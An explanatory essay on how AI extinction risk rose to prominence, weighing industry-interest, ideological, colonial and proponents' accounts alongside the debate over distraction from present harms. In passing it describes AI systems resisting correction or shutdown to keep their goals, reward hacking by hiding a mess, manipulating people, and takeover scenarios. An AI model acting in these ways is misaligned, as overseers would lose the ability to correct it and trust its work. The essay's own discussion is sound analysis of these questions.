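# How AI extinction risk became a research and policy priority, and whether other concerns were sidelined

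## The dispute, its terms and four separate claims

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI kills all humans. Around 2000, a few people discussed it on mailing lists. By 2026, researchers held conferences on it, governments had met at summits about it, and legislators were drafting laws with it in mind. People disagree about how this happened. Some critics say that a small, well-funded network put the risk on the agenda and sidelined people whom AI already harms, including Indigenous peoples, Black communities and much of the Global South. Others answer that people were convinced by the arguments and the technology's progress, or that nobody lost anything.

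Someone new to the subject in late 2026 would have encountered warnings about AI extinction risk and objections to them at the same time. Attention had surged in September, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hundreds of researchers and executives had given a similar warning in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard supports this by pointing out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in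 classrooms was growing across party lines.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a different charge in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Gebru said companies market faulty products as all-powerful and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws do not make them liable. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objected that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that public culture had few means of questioning what technologists say about their own inventions. These complaints can be true independently, since lobbying for self-regulation and a loss of attention to biased software can each occur without the other.

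*Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects several replies to critics from researchers who worry about extinction. These researchers say that critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, that AI's abilities are growing unpredictably, and that nobody has a method for keeping its goals compatible with human ones. On this view, working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Some also deny that their side has the larger share of resources. Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about probability. One side expects that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while the other considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.

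That disagreement makes "distraction" an awkward word. It combines a factual claim, that attention moved, with a judgement that it should have stayed where it was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will call the same shift overdue. Records and experiments can help test only the factual claim.

### Two research communities

The dispute is roughly between two groups of researchers, one in AI safety and the other in AI ethics. AI safety is research and policy work on keeping capable AI systems under control and preventing severe harm. AI ethics is research and policy work on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy.

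A typical safety problem is how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their answers, which works as long as judging an answer is easier than writing one. Once a model is more capable than the judge, the judge's approval is weak evidence that an answer is good. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, called debate, in which the system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a human picks the winner. Proponents hope that a person who could not have checked the answer can still judge whether its defence held up.

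AI ethics researchers study harms such as those caused by software that sorts job applications and marks down women and members of racial minorities. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, stresses that such harm arises in ordinary operation. Nobody has lost control of the software or used it maliciously, and the employer may consider it a success. Ethics researchers ask whom it rejected, on what grounds, and who is accountable.

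The two fields also developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces safety to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines with general intelligence, and ethics to an older tradition of studying algorithms in society, which grew once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives the usual contrast in priorities, in which safety focuses on robustness, alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and long-term existential risk, while ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate social effects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, whereas AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself and publishes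 much of its newest work in preprints and blog posts. A count of conference papers alone will therefore miss a good deal of safety research.

Both labels are shorthand. Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps mainly to show that the division is a caricature. Many people hold views from both camps or from neither, and the two sides support many of the same policy proposals. The vocabulary is also misleading, because calling bias a "near-term" issue suggests that it will soon go away, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest after a biased police prediction is not a safety matter for the person arrested.

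### Where AI safety stops

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three ways to define the field of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. A study of biased hiring software then counts as safety research just as much as a study of runaway superintelligence. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in a technical system, estimating their likelihood and managing them.

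Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would endorse the broad Safety Conception if asked, but often behave as though the catastrophic one were true. Several of the definitions they quote begin with harm in general, then narrow to long-term or existential risk a phrase or a sentence later.

They favor the broad definition, partly for a technical reason. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in its training text, and treating them as separate subjects hides this common cause. Their other reason is political, since how a field is defined affects which experts governments consult and which projects funders consider. They say that work on catastrophe would lose only its *automatic* priority under the broad definition, and would still come first if it turned out to reduce more harm than the alternatives, which they doubt.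 This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people can agree on how to weigh a small chance of extinction against the certainty of discrimination, and the two communities do not.

The broad definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or about justice for people an AI system has already wronged, are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

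The choice of definition affects any measurement of the two fields. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race falls, uses the definition of safety that prevails in AI developers' documents. That definition is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review that also covers systemic risks. Under the study's rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a problem of the most advanced systems. *Whose Safety?* therefore acknowledges that the statement "race research is classified as ethics" is "partly true by construction", and does not rest its argument on it.

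Policy texts differ in the same way. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which treats discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough that groups can work together under it without agreeing on what it means.

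### Extinction, existential risk and two philosophies

"Extinction risk" is the plainest of the terms. It means the risk that AI causes the death of every human, whether because a system escapes control or because someone uses one as a weapon.

"Existential risk" is broader than extinction risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk that, if realized, would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk*, specified the potential for *desirable* development, so a future in which people survive under a permanent tyranny may qualify.

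Both versions define the risk in terms of humanity as a whole. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a decade of Nazi-style rule, as "endurable" because humanity could recover. He added that such events could still be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. The destruction of one people, with its language and its hold on its land, therefore doesn't qualify unless it also cuts off everyone else's future. Many critics object to this. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave during the 2023 British AI safety summit. Harris asked whether an abusive partner's explicit deepfakes are not existential for the woman they threaten.

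Effective altruism is an intellectual project and a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or working time can benefit others most, and then acts on the answer. Its followers aim to give a stranger's wellbeing the same weight as a neighbour's. It is relevant to this dispute because critics see it as part of the philosophy behind AI safety.

Longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. If future people matter and there could be enormously many of them, extinction would prevent all their lives as well as end the lives of everyone now living, so even slightly reducing its probability may look better than a large benefit today. But people can worry about extinction without holding this view. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can object to the risk for the sake of people already alive.

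### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint that extinction risk has crowded out everything else contains four claims:

1. Extinction risk became prominent.
2. It became dominant.
3. It displaced other concerns.
4. Particular groups had little say.

Prominence concerns a single topic over time. A researcher can establish it by comparing earlier and later counts of newspaper stories, grants or clauses in laws, without looking at any rival topic.

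One concern dominates when it receives more attention, money or rule-making than the others in a specified arena over the same period. The result can depend on how AI safety is defined, because counting bias research as part of AI safety or as a separate concern can change which category is larger.

Displacement is the causal claim that a concern received less attention or funding than it would have if extinction risk had not become a priority. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the evidence has to be indirect. An experimenter can test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction risk lowers attention to present harms, by showing some people a warning about extinction and then asking how much they worry about those harms. A historian might find minutes showing that a foundation closed one programme to pay for another.

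Whether attention to extinction risk sidelined other concerns depends largely on whether the resource in question is fixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between the fields as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding, and Bristow and colleagues list how far resources are zero-sum as one of the points in dispute. The answer probably varies by resource. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days, but a donor to AI safety might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or kept the money, rather than funding work on other AI concerns.

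Sidelining happens to people rather than topics. A group is sidelined when it has little say over an agenda that affects it, whatever the cause. The relevant evidence is who sat on panels, who wrote papers, whom ministries consulted, and what members of the group themselves report. A group can be sidelined even when attention to extinction risk isn't the cause. For example, if every available grant went to AI ethics, Indigenous peoples could still be left out of decisions about data on their own lands.

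### Overtaking without displacing

Of the four claims, people most often confuse dominance and displacement. Suppose funders give topic A 10 units and topic B 40, and some years later give A 60 and B 50. A has overtaken B, and B's share of the total has fallen from 80 percent to about 45 percent, even though B receives 10 units more than before. Whether A displaced B depends on how much B would have received in the later year if A had stayed small, which the accounts don't show. The displacement is that amount minus the 50 units B actually received.

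| B's budget if A had stayed small | B's actual budget | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 80, because the same donors would have spent more on B | 50 | 30 |
| 50, because A's new donors cared only about A | 50 | 0 |
| 40, because interest in A brought new donors to B as well | 50 | −10 (B gained) |

The published accounts would be identical in every row. A fall in B's budget would not prove displacement either, since B could drop from 40 to 30 because its main donor went bankrupt. Displacement can also happen without A overtaking B, as when A rises from 10 to 20 while B stays at 40 but would otherwise have reached 50. The budget doesn't show whether anyone was sidelined, since B's 50 units might all go to institutes in rich countries that give no vote to the communities they study.

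### Six arenas

Each claim also needs to be checked separately in six areas: research, philanthropy, government, company rules, the media and public opinion. The evidence differs in each. Research can be measured in papers and citations, philanthropy in dollars, media coverage in stories and airtime, and public opinion in survey answers. For government, the evidence is laws, budgets and summit declarations. For company rules, it is mainly frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Extinction risk could lead in one area and trail in another, since a topic that gets heavy newspaper coverage may attract hardly any grants.

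The arenas do affect one another. For example, a foundation might pay for a fellowship, the fellow might help draft a bill, and a newspaper might report on the bill. A modest grant could therefore matter more than its size suggests, but anyone claiming this has to trace how the grant influenced the law, because the connection doesn't appear in the totals for either arena.

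## Theories of why extinction risk gained priority

The links between grants, fellowships and bills do not by themselves explain why funders made the grants or why legislators listened. Writers on the subject offer four explanations: the commercial interests of AI companies, the beliefs of a few linked movements, the lasting effects of colonial rule, and the strength of the case for taking extinction risk seriously. More than one can be right, since a company may profit from repeating a warning even if it is true.

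### Industry interest

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that warning that AI could kill everyone is good marketing for the companies building it. The warning makes their product seem immensely powerful, which helps to justify huge valuations for companies that have yet to show steady profits. It also makes the builders look like the only people qualified to guard against the danger. And they can present moving fast as a form of caution, because a less careful rival might otherwise get there first.

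O'Sullivan treats the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as evidence of the company's real priorities. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over a lack of candour. Altman returned after employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave and Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire them.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, adds that extinction risk creates no near-term liability for investors, because a company's profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if everyone is dead. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, could cost investors money next year. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a related pattern, in which promises about a vague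 and distant future hold investors' interest because nobody can check them. The claim that nobody can check them has weakened as the forecasts have moved closer. Ball quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that AI's builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a forecast people will be able to check.

All of this could be true without anyone lying. Ball suspects that technology executives have promoted the myth of their own genius for so long that they now believe it.

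The main reply is that industries with dangerous products usually play the danger down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives tobacco and energy companies as examples, and argues that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. It also cites a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. AI companies have also taken different public positions on the risk. Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, called for full attention to AI's current problems and doubted the futuristic predictions.

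Commercial interest also can't explain where the idea came from, so at most, companies amplified it. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s and to a subculture of futurists that formed long before OpenAI existed.

### Seven movements and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the origin in ideology. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements:

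- transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings through technology
- extropianism and cosmism, two similar hopes of settling space and creating "posthuman" minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence
- rationalism, a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky to improve how people reason
- effective altruism and longtermism

Strictly speaking, Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The warnings come into it because they regard the hope and the fear as products of one worldview. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument, which goes roughly like this:

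1. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. The other six movements have close ties to it, and many people belong to several of them.
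3. The movements share a preoccupation with IQ, which Gebru and Torres trace to the first eugenicists, and they have the backing of billionaires.
4. They also share a picture of how history ends. Superhuman AI brings paradise if its goals match human ones and doom if they don't, which gives believers a reason to build it and a reason to warn about it.
5. Companies acting on this picture build systems for every purpose, which nobody can test properly because nobody can list what they are for. Calling the work "safety" then helps them to escape blame for the damage.

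*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but considers the TESCREAL ideology just as integral to the race to build AGI.

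A milder version of this explanation leaves out eugenics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the academic study of existential risk. Scholars who take this approach rely on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, and define existential risk by the vast future value that humanity could lose. Most people don't share those assumptions, which is a problem for scholars who speak on behalf of humanity.

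The simpler of two good objections to the TESCREAL argument is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which statisticians still use. Whether a badly designed AI system would resist being switched off depends on how the system works, whatever the origins of the concern. But those origins are still relevant to why the idea gained influence, and they may help explain why some premises seemed obvious to the people who first held them.

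In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the acronym groups together people who disagree about nearly everything. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the result to wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for deaths, because AI could save the sick and the starving. Brennan concedes that both men assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future, and that the acronym helps outsiders notice this. But people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology, as Republicans and Democrats do in believing in elections, and many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

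Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while people who don't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This understates the role of philosophy. Nobody has data on how often superintelligence causes human extinction, so people have to judge the probability from arguments, and their philosophy affects which arguments they choose to read.

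### Visions that institutions act on

Sociologists have a less accusatory way to study beliefs of this kind. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that a group shares, performs in public and builds into its institutions. Whether or not an imaginary is accurate, sociologists study its effects, such as which research people fund and which laws they think possible.

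In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text each from Andreessen, DAIR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI's researchers put survival first and want international controls. Andreessen puts growth first and regards regulation as an enemy. DAIR's researchers want technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse harmful systems. MIRI and Andreessen, both supposedly part of the TESCREAL bundle, therefore want opposite things from governments.

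Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three groups narrow the policy debate by treating the future as fixed. This conclusion fits DAIR poorly, because they themselves describe its researchers as thinking that people can reshape or reject AI. They also examine only one text per group, which can show what a vision contains but not why ministers adopted it.

### Coloniality

The work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and philosopher, bears on what people mean when they say that AI threatens "humanity", though she did not write about AI extinction. Wynter holds that European thinkers took one kind of person, whom she calls Man, and treated him as the standard for being human. *Consciousness the Self and Sylvia Wynters Notions of the Human* (2022) outlines how that standard changed. Man ranked highest at first because he was Christian and later, as Europe became more secular, because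 he was rational. Both versions were used to justify enslaving people and taking their land. In Wynter's account, these exclusions were not an oversight, because such a standard works only if some people fall short of it.

When Spaniards in the colonial period told the Cenú, in what is now Colombia, that the pope had given their land to the king of Castile, the Cenú saw through the claim and replied that the pope must have been drunk, since he had given away what was not his. Woodard (2025), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, draws on Wynter to ask who belongs to the "we" that causes extinction and who belongs to the "we" that faces it.

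Applied to AI, the argument is that a disaster counts as the end of the world only when it reaches the people at the centre of the definition. Many Indigenous people say their world has already ended once. The fear of superintelligence is also ironic, because it is partly a fear that something more rational will treat humans the way men who called themselves rational once treated everyone else.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply this tradition of thought to AI. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they distinguish centres of power, or metropoles, from the peripheries that live with the metropoles' decisions. One of their examples is the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines from 2017, whose drafters concentrated on autonomous weapons and AGI safety but did not recognise that conflict zones in developing countries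 face such security risks first. Another is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there. The world took notice only once Western democracies were affected. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, when they wrote the paper.

Extinction would kill people in the periphery too, so preventing it favours nobody. But that doesn't mean everyone has had a say in how much to spend on preventing it or what to give up.

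I find no such answer to a different problem, which is timing.

Coloniality explains who was absent from discussions of AI risk much better than it explains why the participants began to talk about extinction rather than another risk. Colonial patterns of power are centuries old, while worry about human extinction from AI spread from mailing lists to summits in about two decades. Mohamed and colleagues themselves caution that dividing the world into centre and periphery can oversimplify people's lives.

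### The proponents' account

People who worry about extinction explain its priority more directly, by saying that the arguments are good and AI keeps improving. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write for MIRI that the field is on course to build systems far beyond human ability with "no robust means to steer and control their behavior". They expect loss of control by default, probably ending in extinction. They also list misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as risks.

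The standard argument for extinction risk starts from the premise that developers cannot state exactly what they want, much as King Midas failed to foresee that his food would turn to gold. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, identifies two supports for the argument. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better goals. The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and the resistance succeeds if such systems can also improve themselves until they far outstrip people. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or rely on a theory about the value of future generations.

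Proponents of the extinction-risk argument can point to people it has persuaded. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Barnett and Scher's proposal is also hard to reconcile with the theory that extinction risk gained priority because it served industry's interests. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development, and they expect to recommend using it, which would be ruinous for the companies.

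Critics dispute the last steps of the argument. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that a system could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to intervene before one existed. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could earn money and manipulate people into helping it. The two sides perhaps disagree most about how much anyone can achieve through intelligence alone, and neither has settled the question.

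O'Sullivan also disputes the history. He thinks the idea spread because a rich movement gave it money and access to power, not because experts broadly agreed. But every argument needs people to promote it, and a funded fellowship can help them promote a good argument as easily as a bad one.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What records should show | What would count against it |
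|---|---|---|
| Industry interest | Companies voice extinction risk while resisting rules on present harm | Companies support costly rules on present harm |
| Ideology | Concern, grants and jobs cluster among people with longtermist or transhumanist views | People who reject those views become just as concerned |
| Coloniality | The people missing from AI safety are missing from AI ethics too | AI ethics gives them a much larger say |
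| Proponents' account | Concern spreads outside the founding network as capabilities grow | Concern follows grants and campaigns, whatever the capabilities |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Companies resist most rules that cost them money, so opposition to a law on biased software is poor evidence of a strategy. Stronger evidence would be a company accepting binding rules on catastrophe while fighting rules on discrimination.

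The proponents' prediction has a similar problem. AI capabilities and spending on advocacy have grown over the same years, so a rise in public concern is consistent with either explanation. Better evidence would be people with no ties to the movement's funders changing their minds after a particular system appeared.

The coloniality prediction has some support. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, which found that Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented. Researchers can test the same prediction on research papers by counting how many name Black communities.

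### The distraction argument

Critics say the focus on extinction risk distracts from present harms, whatever caused that focus. Their argument depends on three premises: attention and money are limited, extinction risk takes up some of both, and present harms would otherwise have received that share. Richards and colleagues defend the first premise at length, arguing that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. They add that people take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention concentrates on the same issues. They conclude that making extinction a "global priority", as the 2023 statement urged, must draw resources away from problems such as surveillance and biased decisions. The group, which includes a Google vice president, still wants some research on extinction to continue.

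They say much less about where the resources would otherwise have gone. Their more interesting point is that a rule meant to address one concern can worsen another. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense to someone who fears that a system will escape human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If so, a law meant to reduce extinction risk could do harm even if it took no attention away from other concerns.

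Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation
- it lets companies frame the public debate around the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems

According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from present harms if it has these effects. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives were already powerful before that worry spread. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on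 catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction claim "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

These accounts are more persuasive about why extinction risk gained priority than about whether it displaced other concerns. Their evidence against displacement includes search trends and continued funding, which suggest that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. But that interest might have been higher without the focus on extinction risk. Newsom's veto is similarly ambiguous, because legislators had already spent time on the bill that could have gone to other concerns. Survey experiments can test for displacement more directly.

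Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues count it as evidence that politicians still attended to bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan notes that it mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large future models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the order covers a balanced range of topics but its binding duties focus more on future systems.

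### How small a risk is worth attention

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He also argued that needless worry wastes money, while dismissing a real danger could kill eight billion people, so the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who want to dismiss the danger.

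Price uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity.

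This principle could let anyone win an argument by describing a big enough disaster. Loi and colleagues say longtermists do this by arguing that even a tiny probability of disaster, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any present wrong. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of infinite punishment makes it prudent to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

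This criticism applies if the loss is treated as infinite, because any probability above zero then gives the same infinite expected loss. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the probability matters a great deal. A 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 10 million chance means 800. Price's case works with the finite figures, and he adds that the probabilities people actually claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

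Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities, taken from polls of experts, are only personal judgements, and that multiplying them makes them look more precise than they are. Price replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is fair, but his principle establishes only that the risk deserves serious attention, not how much attention or what should be cut when budgets are tight. Price would rather not choose between the two kinds of risk, and asks why people can't care about both.

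### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh offers a way to care about both extinction risk and other concerns about AI. She argues that most writers assume a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or permanently cripples humanity. She adds an *accumulative* kind, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

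The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network, and other parts amplify it, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh applies this to economic, political and military systems in a scenario set in 2040 that she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, each problem makes the others harder to fix. Fabricated evidence makes public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs.

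If she is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and the two communities compete less than they think. Loi and colleagues sketch a similar chain, in which rights violations weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against a grave threat. They consider this about as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists give it much less attention because it is harder to model.

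A scenario can show that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, and without them nobody can tell a society near collapse from one in temporary difficulty. She also says that not every social harm has existential implications. A hiring program that rejects Black applicants may ruin careers for years without bringing civilisation closer to collapse.

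The accumulative view therefore gives the critics limited support. It gives present harms a higher priority when they endanger everyone, and Wynter's readers object to that standard. Someone who thinks discrimination matters because of what it does to its victims doesn't need to show that it might also endanger everyone.

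## Histories and field studies of the AI safety community

People feared that machines might escape human control before any organisation existed to prevent it. Wang quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines were bringing a catastrophe nearer. One of the first organisations to work on the problem had at first tried to build such machines sooner.

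### From the Singularity Institute to ChatGPT

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, which later became MIRI, to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff), the institute's staff then realised that a superintelligence could do enormous harm, up to killing everyone, and in 2005 they began working to prevent that. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes the original purpose slightly differently, as preparing for a "technological singularity", the moment when AI progress would accelerate sharply. On both accounts the founders were enthusiastic about the technology before they came to fear it, and they had no product to sell in 2005.

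Nick Bostrom brought the subject into a university with his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risks of all kinds, including AI. Campos and Schiff date the institute to 2003, but the institute gave 2005 as its first year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that Bostrom published a paper in 2003 with the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a machine ordered to make paperclips that uses up everything within reach, including people. Critics complained that only a minority of the staff at MIRI and the Oxford institute had a background in technical AI research.

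In the late 2000s, Yudkowsky's readers gathered on LessWrong, a shared blog that formed around his essays. It gave them a common reading list and a set of norms. Members admired people who accepted uncomfortable conclusions, and they preferred to settle questions, including moral ones, by calculation.

Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which started in 2010 and was the first company with the stated mission of building AGI. So people who feared AGI helped to finance an attempt to build it. Émile Torres, who spent about ten years in the movement before becoming a critic, sees no paradox, since the TESCREAL worldview includes both hope for AGI and fear of it. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argues that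 without this worldview people almost certainly would not be talking about AGI today. The introduction to Thiel is good evidence that the movement had access to people building and funding AI, but much weaker evidence for Torres's claim.

Bostrom had corresponded with MIRI members on mailing lists for more than a decade before his *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers from universities and companies met people worried about superintelligence. An open letter on research priorities followed. Its text referred to avoiding pitfalls rather than extinction, so scientists could sign it without sharing Yudkowsky's fears. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research the same month.

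Effective altruism, which got its name in 2011, brought steady money and new leaders. Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge-fund manager who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011. He changed his mind in 2015 and built the AI programme at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that soon became the field's main funder. Campos and Schiff describe power shifting in these years from MIRI to Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The newcomers were less pessimistic than MIRI. They expected AI to improve gradually rather than in one leap, and thought people could solve the technical problems along the way.

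Amodei, Christiano and others also made the subject respectable in computer science with a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits it with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda of five problems. Researchers could work on these without taking a position on human extinction. One problem is negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer. Another is reward hacking, as when the robot earns its reward by hiding the mess.

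The field was still small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called it "nascent", though it already had regular workshops at the big AI conferences. After 2020 Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to found the Alignment Research Center. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the community had people inside the leading companies, a large funder and a supply of trained recruits.

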